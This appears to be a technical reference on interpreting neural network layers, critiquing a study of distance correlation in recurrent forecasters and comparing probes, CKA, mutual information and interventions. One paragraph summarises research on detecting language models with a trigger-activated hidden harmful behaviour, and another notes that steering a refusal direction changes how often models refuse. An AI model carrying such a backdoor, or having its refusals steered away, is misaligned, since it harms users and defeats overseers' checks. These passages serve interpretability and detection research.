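The larger error for MA(1) is weak evidence about the network, because the noise that arrives with each new value is unpredictable. For any MA(1) series with normal noise, it accounts for at least half of the variance. The reported autocorrelation of about 0.5 implies that the best possible forecast from 20 values has an error of about 0.52 (calculated for this reference), and the network's 0.602 is not far above that. Most of this error would remain with any forecaster, although Salazar and Banerjee conclude that the network struggles with moving average processes "even under ideal low lag structures".

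### A layer that forgets nothing

Irrelevant inputs can cause much of the fall in the scores. An AR(5) series in which only the fifth lag matters consists of five independent, interleaved sequences. The next value belongs to one of them, so 16 of the 20 values in the window are unrelated to it. Layer 1 has received only one value, which happens to be relevant. Each irrelevant value the network receives afterwards adds to the distances between examples and so lowers the score.

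If the final layer stored all 20 values unchanged, it would lose no information, but its score would still be well below that of layer 1. The next table shows how much lower the score would be, as calculated for this reference. The calculation assumes normal noise, one active lag per process and a best score that comes from the oldest value alone.

| Series | Best layer, reported | All 20 values stored | Apparent loss | Final layer, reported | Reported loss |
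|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(5) | 0.916 | 0.62 | 32% | 0.436 | 52% |
| AR(20) | 0.964 | 0.44 | 55% | 0.356 | 63% |
| MA(20) | 0.435 | 0.21 | 51% | 0.093 | 79% |

A layer with perfect memory would therefore appear to lose about a third to a half of its information. The real layers score even lower, possibly because they give more weight to recent values. If the useful sequence in AR(5) accounted for 9% of the layer's variance instead of 20%, and the other four sequences shared the rest equally, the score would be about 0.44, close to the reported one. A linear readout could still recover the useful sequence exactly.

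The same reasoning weakens the claim that the layers find the right lags. Layer 1 scores highly for AR(20) because the only value it has received is the relevant one. A network with random weights would probably show the same peak, and so would the raw values. Salazar and Banerjee plot the autocorrelation of the raw series beside their scores, and it peaks in the same places.

### When the score rises and the forecasts get worse

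The paper's appendix repeats the experiments with one setting changed at a time. Readers can therefore compare scores and errors on the same kind of series, without differences in predictability affecting the comparison.

| Setting | AR(10) final score | AR(10) error | MA(1) final score | MA(1) error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.391 | 0.672 | 0.418 | 0.602 |
| 128 units | 0.402 | 0.404 | 0.434 | 0.612 |
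| Learning rate 0.001 | 0.426 | 0.438 | 0.472 | 0.826 |
| Dropout of 0.2 | 0.423 | 1.210 | 0.430 | 0.605 |

For AR(10), a learning rate of 0.001 and a dropout rate of 0.2 gave almost identical scores, but the error with dropout was nearly three times as large. For MA(1), the network with the highest score made the worst forecasts. The higher learning rate raised both the final-layer score and the error for all four MA series in the study.

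Overfitting is a likely cause. The scores use training windows, whose noise the network may have memorised.

The strong relationship between scores and errors across the 16 series mostly reflects how predictable each series is from its recent values. A series such as AR(1), whose next value is close to the current one, tends to produce both high scores and small errors in any reasonable network.

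### Scores that could be noise

The paper uses the uncorrected score and reports no shuffled baseline. Cutting 20-step windows from the training data gives about 3,180 examples for most series and 1,180 for NASDAQ. By Székely and Rizzo's formula, unrelated data would score about 0.03 to 0.09 with 3,180 examples and 0.05 to 0.15 with 1,180, assuming independent, normally distributed windows (calculated for this reference). The low end of each range is for a layer that behaves like a single unit, and the high end is for a layer of 64 independent, equally variable units.

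Without a shuffled baseline, we therefore cannot distinguish the final-layer scores of 0.093 for MA(20) and 0.114 for NASDAQ from zero. If the null level for MA(20) is near 0.09, the score also could not show a loss larger than the reported 79%, even if more dependence were lost.

Similarity between windows raises the null level further, and the effect is severe for AR(20). Its best score implies a Pearson correlation of about 0.98 between values 20 steps apart, so each of its 20 interleaved sequences changes very slowly. Two unrelated sequences then show as much chance correlation as they would with only about 80 independent examples (calculated for this reference). With 80 examples, even a single unrelated unit would score about 0.2, and a wide layer would score more. This estimate is rough because chance nonlinear patterns die out faster than linear ones, but a good part of AR(20)'s 0.356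 could be chance.

### Variance that changes and signs that nobody can forecast

Salazar and Banerjee report low scores for the two GARCH series and conclude that the activations cannot model changing variance, noting that the forecasts miss the spikes. But in a GARCH series, the past affects only the size of the next value, and the sign is random. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is therefore always zero, which gives an error of about 1 on standardised data. The two networks had average errors of 1.037 and 1.080, close to this minimum.

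The final-layer scores were 0.259 for GARCH(2,2) and 0.202 for GARCH(4,4), while the autocorrelations were close to zero. Dependence in the variance would produce this pattern. Suppose, as a simplified example, that one unit indicates with certainty whether the next value comes from a calm spell, with a standard deviation of 1, or an equally common turbulent one, with a standard deviation of 3. The next value has a mean of zero in both cases, so its Pearson correlation with the unit is zero, but its distance correlation is 0.33 (calculated for this reference). Even a unit that perfectly indicates the variance therefore gets a fairly low score, and the GARCH scores are not far below it.

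Other work on time series has also found dependence that autocorrelation misses. *Applications of Distance Correlation to Time Series* (Davis, Matsui and colleagues, 2016) examined Amazon's daily stock returns from 1997 to 2004. Neither the autocorrelation of the returns nor that of their squares revealed any dependence, but the distance correlation between returns on different days exceeded the range from 1,000 random shuffles. Edelmann and colleagues give an artificial example in which each value is the product of the three latest noise terms. With 2,000 values, distance correlation revealed the dependence between nearby values, but autocorrelation did not. *Conditional correlation estimation and serial dependence identification* (2024) used an autocorrelation restricted to part of the distribution, which detected dependence that ordinary autocorrelation missed in 250 values from a GARCH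 process.

The NASDAQ series may be similar. The paper describes the data as daily index values but later calls them returns, and autocorrelations near zero fit only returns. The variance of stock returns often changes over time, so some dependence is likely, although a score of 0.114 on 1,180 windows doesn't establish it.

A low score against the next value therefore does not indicate a fault in the GARCH networks. Scoring a layer against the square or absolute value of the next observation would test whether it tracks the variance. A low score on that test would not show that training failed either, because the networks are trained to minimise squared error, and representing the variance does not reduce that error when the best forecast is always zero.

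### Comparing networks with heatmaps

Salazar and Banerjee also computed distance correlations between the layers of different networks and displayed them as heatmaps. In one comparison, two networks learned the AR(8) series described above, one from windows of six values and the other from windows of ten. Layers 1 to 6 of the smaller network closely resembled layers 5 to 10 of the larger one, but the smaller network's error was much higher, at 1.18 compared with 0.496. Its window did not include the value eight steps back, which is the only one that matters for the forecast.

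Salazar and Banerjee correctly attribute the poor forecasts to the missing value. They also suggest that the smaller network has learned activations like those of the larger one. A simpler explanation may be that the matching layers have just received the same value, which might make two untrained networks look similar too.

They also conclude from heatmaps that the number of units matters less than the window length. They base this on an ARMA(1,2) series, where the layers of networks with 8 and 128 units looked alike. In the paper's appendix, however, doubling the units from 64 to 128 reduced the AR(10) error from 0.672 to 0.404.

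### What stands and what would settle the rest

The forecast errors alone show that the networks failed on series with long lags, where they did not use a useful value in the window. For AR(20), a forecast based only on the oldest value in the window would have an error of about 0.05, compared with the network's 1.281. For MA(20), the same approach would give about 0.75, compared with the network's 1.056 (both estimates for the simple forecast were calculated for this reference).

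It is unclear whether the final layer had lost that value or the dense layer had failed to extract it. Training may also have been too short, since 35 epochs with batches of 64 windows amount to only about 1,750 weight updates, and the higher learning rate cut the AR(10) error by a third. The following measurements would help distinguish loss from dilution.

| Measurement | If the final layer has lost the information | If it holds the information among other values |
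|---|---|---|
| Train a linear probe on each layer to predict the next value, and test it on new windows | The probe does much worse on the final layer than on the best one | The probe does about as well on the final layer |
| Train a linear probe on the final layer to recover the relevant past value | The probe fails | The probe succeeds |
| Score the raw values that each layer has read so far | The layers' scores fall much further | Both sets of scores fall by similar amounts |

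The third comparison is the weakest, because a layer that gives little weight to old values can score far below the raw window without losing information. Scoring an untrained copy of the network as well would show whether the peaks at the right lags depend on training. Shuffling blocks much longer than 20 steps would give a null level for each series, although AR(20) changes so slowly that it would need very long blocks or many separate series. Computing bias-corrected scores on the test windows would reduce the effects of layer width and overfitting.

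One could also test whether the forecast errors still depend on the past. If they do, the network has left some structure unused, though with a GARCH series even the best possible forecast would have errors that depend on the past. The test needs care because fitting a model changes how its errors behave. Davis and colleagues fitted an AR(9) model to 6,226 daily wind speeds from Kilkenny in Ireland. The distance correlations among the model's errors did not look unusual compared with those of pure noise. But when they based the comparison on series simulated from the fitted model, refitting the model to each one, some of the correlations at the first eight lags were larger than expected.

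## When to use a trained probe, another measure or an intervention

Salazar and Banerjee wanted to know how much useful information their networks kept, which distance correlation does not measure directly. A trained probe shows whether a layer's activations can be used to predict the target well, mutual information measures how much information the activations and the target share, and an intervention can show whether the network uses that information.

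### Can a model predict the target from this layer?

A linear probe computes its prediction as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector and the weights W and constant b are learned in training. The function g leaves Wh + b unchanged when the probe predicts a number, such as a price, and converts it into probabilities when the probe predicts a class. The probe's performance on new examples is easy to interpret, for example as an average error of €20,000, while a distance correlation of 0.4 has no such plain meaning.

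With enough training data, a linear probe can ignore irrelevant units, such as the 4,095 that lowered the distance correlation in the earlier copied-unit example. However, it cannot predict x² from x, or the product of the two XOR units from the units themselves. A probe with a hidden layer can learn both relationships, and distance correlation detects them when the network layer being measured is narrow.

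A probe may need many more examples than the distance correlation test. With 170 examples, the test has an even chance of detecting the copied unit. A least-squares probe trained on the same examples would explain about 4% of the variance in new targets (calculated for this reference, using the smallest weights that fit the training data). The probe has 4,096 weights, and with so few examples, many combinations of weights fit the training data exactly. With about 4,100 examples, it would recover the target. A penalty that favours a few nonzero weights would greatly reduce the number needed, but only because it assumes, correctly here, that few units matter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore counts it as a misuse of probing to conclude from low accuracy that a layer does not encode a property.

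For large samples, a linear probe usually takes less computation than distance correlation. With 50,000 examples, one training pass processes 50,000 activation vectors, while distance correlation compares about 1.25 billion pairs of examples.

#### Checking what the probe itself contributes

A probe with enough capacity can reach high accuracy by working out a property that the layer does not represent in any simple form, or by memorising accidental patterns. One remedy is a control task, which replaces the true labels with random ones. In a language model, for example, each word could get a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs. A probe can then do well only by memorising which word has which label. If every occurrence had its own random label instead, no probe could beat chance on new examples.

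Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Suppose a probe with two hidden layers gets 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task, while a linear probe gets 92% and 55%. The linear probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity is 37 percentage points, compared with 5 for the other probe, so its success is better evidence about the layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also recommends comparing the result with a probe trained on random representations. Another option is to score probes by minimum description length, which rewards accuracy and penalises complexity.

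A probe may also learn a property that merely accompanies the target. For example, a probe trained to detect whether a building has a lift might detect the building's height instead. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that spurious correlations are a considerable risk because hidden activations have many dimensions, and recommend testing probes on data that differ from the training data. Testing the lift probe on low buildings with lifts and tall buildings without them would show which property it detects. Distance correlation can also pick up an accompanying property, so it needs the same check.

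Unlike distance correlation, a probe gives a result for each example, so it can serve as a detector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on language models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger switches on. They built a linear detector from the difference in average activations between two contrasting sets of prompts. Neither set needed to contain the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The detector scored a randomly chosen triggered input higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

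### Do distances in the layer match distances in the target?

Distance correlation and centred kernel alignment (CKA) are both suited to this question. CKA starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are. The linear kernel is the dot product x·x′. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − x′|²/(2σ²)), falls from 1 towards 0 as the examples move apart, at a rate that depends on the bandwidth σ.

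Let K and L be the matrices of similarities between activations and between targets. Double-centring them and averaging the products of matching entries, as for squared distance covariance, gives the sample Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). CKA normalises it in the same way as squared distance correlation:

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of Distance-Based and RKHS-Based Statistics in Hypothesis Testing*, proved that distance covariance is a special case of HSIC. The connection had been unclear because no continuous kernel that depends only on x − x′ reproduces distance covariance. Their distance-induced kernel also uses a fixed reference point x₀:

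k(x, x′) = ½ (|x − x₀| + |x′ − x₀| − |x − x′|)

Double-centring removes the first two terms, because each depends on only one example. This leaves −½ times the double-centred distance, so the centred versions of K and L are −½A and −½B. Each product of matching entries is therefore ¼A_ij B_ij, which gives V² = 4 × HSIC. The factor of ¼ cancels between the numerator and denominator of CKA, so CKA with this kernel equals R_n².

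The five-point parabola confirms this. With x₀ = 0, the kernel for any two of the activations (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) is the smaller of their absolute values if they have the same sign, and zero otherwise. The first example's similarity to itself is 2, its row mean is 0.6 and the overall mean is 0.4. The centred entry is therefore 2 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.2, which is −½ times the −2.4 in the matrix A. HSIC is 0.112, a quarter of the squared distance covariance of 0.448, and CKA is 0.266, as before. The linear kernel would give zero, as squared distances did.

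#### Choosing the kernel or the power

The Gaussian kernel needs a bandwidth, while distance correlation uses the plain distance by default. That default isn't always the most sensitive. Sejdinovic and colleagues tested data with a rippled density proportional to 1 + sin(ℓx) sin(ℓy), where a larger ℓ makes the ripples finer and the dependence harder to detect. Distance covariance did better than a Gaussian kernel with the median distance as its bandwidth, and raising the distances to a power below 1 did better still.

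On another benchmark, with 128 examples of two-dimensional vectors, the Gaussian kernel beat plain distances, but distances raised to the power 1/3 beat both. Small powers give more weight to fine detail. An analyst who expects the target to switch rapidly as the activations change could therefore use a smaller power, as long as they choose it before seeing the scores.

### Which weaknesses of CKA carry over

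Uncorrected distance correlation can have a larger bias than uncorrected linear CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* gives an approximation for linear CKA between independent data, which is p/(p + n + 1) for two layers of equal width p and n examples. With 1,024 units in each layer and 1,000 examples, this is 0.51, while R_n² is about 0.80 for independent normal units (calculated for this reference). The bias comes from the diagonal entries of the matrices being compared. Relative to the spread of the other entries, the diagonal entries stand out about twice as far in the distance matrix as in the matrix of dot products. Corrected CKA uses the same U-centring as R*.

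#### Outliers

Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, note that a few extreme outliers can make two perfectly matched representations look unrelated under most similarity measures. Distance correlation shares this weakness, but to a lesser degree than linear CKA, because it does not square the distances. Suppose a unit copies a normally distributed target on 1,000 examples, so that both measures equal 1. Moving one activation far from the rest, while its target stays near the mean, has these effects (calculated for this reference):

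| Position of the outlier | Linear CKA | R_n² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 standard deviations from the mean | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 standard deviations from the mean | 0.001 | 0.30 |

Soares and colleagues propose comparing only the order of distances. Their Triplet Similarity Index is the share of triplets in which the same one of two examples is nearer to the third in both representations. For unrelated data, the index averages ½ at any width or sample size if there are no ties. If 2% of the examples are outliers, they can change the index by at most about 0.06.

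This index works less well with class labels because many label distances tie. For two equally common classes, the index would average about 0.25 for unrelated activations, and it could not exceed about 0.5 even for a layer that separates the classes perfectly, unless the layer's activations also had ties (calculated for this reference).

#### Dominant directions, noise and missing units

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) altered one principal direction of a dataset at a time and compared the result with the original. The effect on CKA was proportional to the square of that direction's variance. Distance correlation behaves almost like linear CKA when both the layer and the target are wide, so a few high-variance directions can dominate it too.

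According to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), if two representations are identical except that one also contains strong noise in irrelevant directions, their linear CKA falls to the order of √(k/n) or less. Here k is the number of dimensions that the noise-free representation occupies, and n is the number of examples. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 examples, that is about 0.1. The same effect lowers distance correlation in wide layers.

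Bias correction can also fail to recover the score when the data include only some of the units, because U-centring corrects for the limited number of examples but not for the missing units. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that when both inputs and units are sampled, a popular corrected CKA estimator can be arbitrarily small for perfectly matched representations. The problem mainly affects brain recordings, since researchers can usually record every unit of an artificial network, but it also matters if someone saves only 500 of 4,096 units to reduce storage.

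### How much information do the layer and the target share?

Mutual information suits questions about whether information survives from layer to layer because, unlike distance correlation, it ignores every invertible transformation.

Mutual information is hard to estimate in many dimensions. Suppose an analyst divides the activation of each of the four hidden units in the flat-pricing network into ten ranges. This creates 10,000 combinations for 200 flats, so most flats could have a combination to themselves. The combinations would then appear to determine the price almost perfectly, even if the activations were random.

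#### Infinite or constant values

In a deterministic network, the true mutual information can also be uninformative. If x varies continuously and a layer computes 2x, each extra decimal digit of the activation adds about 3.3 bits of information about x. The number of digits is unlimited, so the mutual information is infinite. The same is true of any layer that preserves a continuous input exactly.

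A finite estimate then depends on how many ranges the analyst divides the values into. For x spread evenly between 0 and 1, dividing both x and the activation into 100 equal ranges gives 6.6 bits, while 1,000 ranges give 10.0 bits (calculated for this reference). Adding noise also makes the value finite, but the result then depends on the amount of noise.

Mutual information between a layer's activations and class labels is finite. But if each input has one correct class and no two inputs produce the same activations, it is the same for every layer, even in a network with random weights.

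A probe can provide a more useful figure than distance correlation, because it can give a lower bound on the mutual information between a layer's activations and a class label. Apart from sampling error, this bound is the entropy of the labels minus the probe's average cross-entropy loss on new examples, both in bits. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time on two equally common classes and always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.9. The label entropy is 1 bit and the probe's loss is 0.47 bits, so the layer shares at least 0.53 bits with the label (calculated for this reference). Sharkey and colleagues note that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures the mutual information itself. A limited probe can be more useful, because it can show which layers make the information easy to extract.

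#### Intrinsic dimension as a substitute

Basile, Acevedo and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation*, replace the entropies in a normalised form of mutual information with intrinsic dimensions. The intrinsic dimension I_d is the smallest number of coordinates that describes the data with little loss. Cities on a globe have three spatial coordinates, for example, but latitude and longitude describe them almost as well, so their intrinsic dimension is 2. The score is:

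I_dCor = (I_d(X) + I_d(Y) − I_d(X and Y together)) / max(I_d(X), I_d(Y))

For points on a spiral, the horizontal and vertical coordinates each have dimension 1, and so does the spiral, which gives a score of (1 + 1 − 1)/1 = 1. If the coordinates were independent, the points would fill a plane of dimension 2 and the score would be 0. The study estimates dimension from each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours.

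On a spiral of 5,000 points, I_dCor was 0.98 and distance correlation was 0.02, which Basile and colleagues describe as a failure to find a strong signal. The printed values appear to be on the scale of R², since independent data scored 0.00 where R_n would be about 0.03. Even a bias-corrected value of 0.02 gives n × R* = 100, far above the chi-square threshold of 2.84, so distance correlation would easily detect the dependence. However, its value does not reflect how completely the points follow the spiral.

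Their neural network experiment used 15 fully connected layers of 784 units each, with random weights. They fed the network images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compared the input with the final layer's activations. The activation function was LeakyReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a slope. A slope of 1 makes the network linear, and a slope of 0 gives the ordinary ReLU. They lowered the slope from 1 to 0 and averaged the results over ten sets of random weights.

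I_dCor stayed above 0.75 throughout. Distance correlation, two versions of CKA and a linear method based on canonical correlations were high when the network was nearly linear, but dropped below 0.5 by the time the slope reached 0. At any slope above zero, distance correlation falls because the network rearranges the examples, not because it loses information. Random square weight matrices are almost always invertible, and so is the LeakyReLU, so the final layer still determines the input exactly. Basile and colleagues acknowledge that I_dCor is less informative about geometry because it is insensitive to such rearrangement.

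I_dCor also detected more similarity between trained networks. On images and captions from a news dataset, it averaged 0.66 over pairs of different models, compared with 0.25 to 0.29 for the other measures. Those measures, including distance correlation, detected clear similarity only between two image models or two text models, while I_dCor also detected it between image and text models.

However, the estimates also have errors. When the study randomly shuffled the pairing of image representations, I_dCor should have been zero, but it averaged 0.17 and reached 0.39 for one network. The permutation tests correctly gave large p-values, so the score needs a shuffled baseline, as distance correlation does.

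I_dCor also works poorly for comparing a wide layer with a single number. A layer that has an intrinsic dimension of 100 and fully determines the price would score only (100 + 1 − 100)/100 = 0.01. An error of one dimension in estimating the layer's intrinsic dimension would be as large as the entire signal.

### Does the network use this information?

Suppose the flat-pricing network has a fifth hidden unit that copies the floor area but has an outgoing weight of zero. The network's estimates depend on floor area through the other four units. If the fifth unit has a Pearson correlation of 0.9 with the estimates and both are normally distributed, their distance correlation is 0.87. A probe could also predict the estimates well from this unit. But setting the unit to any value leaves every estimate unchanged. More data would only confirm the dependence, which arises because the unit and the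 estimates both depend on floor area.

A unit can also affect the output when its distance correlation with the output is zero. If a network outputs the XOR target from earlier, each of the two units scores zero on its own, but flipping either one reverses the output for every example.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that a layer can retain information from earlier processing even if later layers never access it. Both this review and Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and then testing them with interventions, and the same advice applies to distance correlation.

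#### Removing or replacing an activation

An intervention changes part of a layer while the rest of the network runs as usual. It can follow these steps:

1. Use a score or a probe to choose a unit or direction.
2. Run the network on new examples and record its outputs.
3. Run it again on the same examples, changing only the chosen unit or direction.
4. Measure the change in the outputs, for example in euros.
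5. Repeat with randomly chosen units or directions of similar variance, to find out how much any change of that size matters.

The result of an intervention depends on the value used to replace a unit's activation. If the unit's values always lie between 90 and 110, setting it to zero gives later layers an input far outside the range they normally receive. Replacing it with its average of 100 removes the differences between examples with less disturbance. Using the unit's value from another example also keeps it within its normal range.

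Information often lies along a direction that combines many units. Amnesic probing removes the direction w that a linear probe has found:

h̃ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

The new activation h̃ has no component along w. Other directions may still carry the same property, so researchers can train a new probe on h̃, remove its direction and repeat. If the network's performance then drops substantially, the removed information probably contributed to it. However, the removal can be imperfect and may damage other information that shares those directions.

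Activation patching copies part of the network's activations from one example into another. For the flats, a researcher could take the component that represents floor area from a large flat and insert it while the network processes a small one. If the estimate rises towards that of the large flat, the network uses the component. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations and checks whether the output shifts as predicted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that intervening on a direction associated with refusing requests can strongly change how often language models refuse. It cautions that such interventions may affect several features at once or work through unintended pathways, so a successful intervention does not reveal the full mechanism.

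A network may use information even if removing one unit or direction that carries it leaves the output unchanged. Suppose two units hold identical copies of floor area, which is always positive, and the next layer uses the larger value. Setting one copy to zero has no effect on the output, but setting both to zero changes it. Removing groups of units or directions together can reveal such duplicates.

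### Matching the method to the question

| Question | Method | What a positive result means | What a null result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a model predict the target from this layer? | Trained probe, with a control task and new test examples | The activations allow this type of probe to predict the target | The information may be absent, too complicated for the probe, or too hard to learn from the available examples |
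| Do distances in the layer match distances in the target? | Distance correlation or CKA, with bias correction and a shuffled baseline | The two arrangements match more closely than chance would explain | The test found no match, but a few units or directions may still determine the target |
| How much information do they share? | Mutual information estimate, or a lower bound from a probe | A valid lower bound gives the least information they share | The bound may be too loose or the estimate too poor to reveal shared information |
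| Does the network use this information? | Removal, patching or steering, with random changes for comparison | The changed activation affects the output on the tested inputs | The network may not use it, or another unit or direction may carry the same information |
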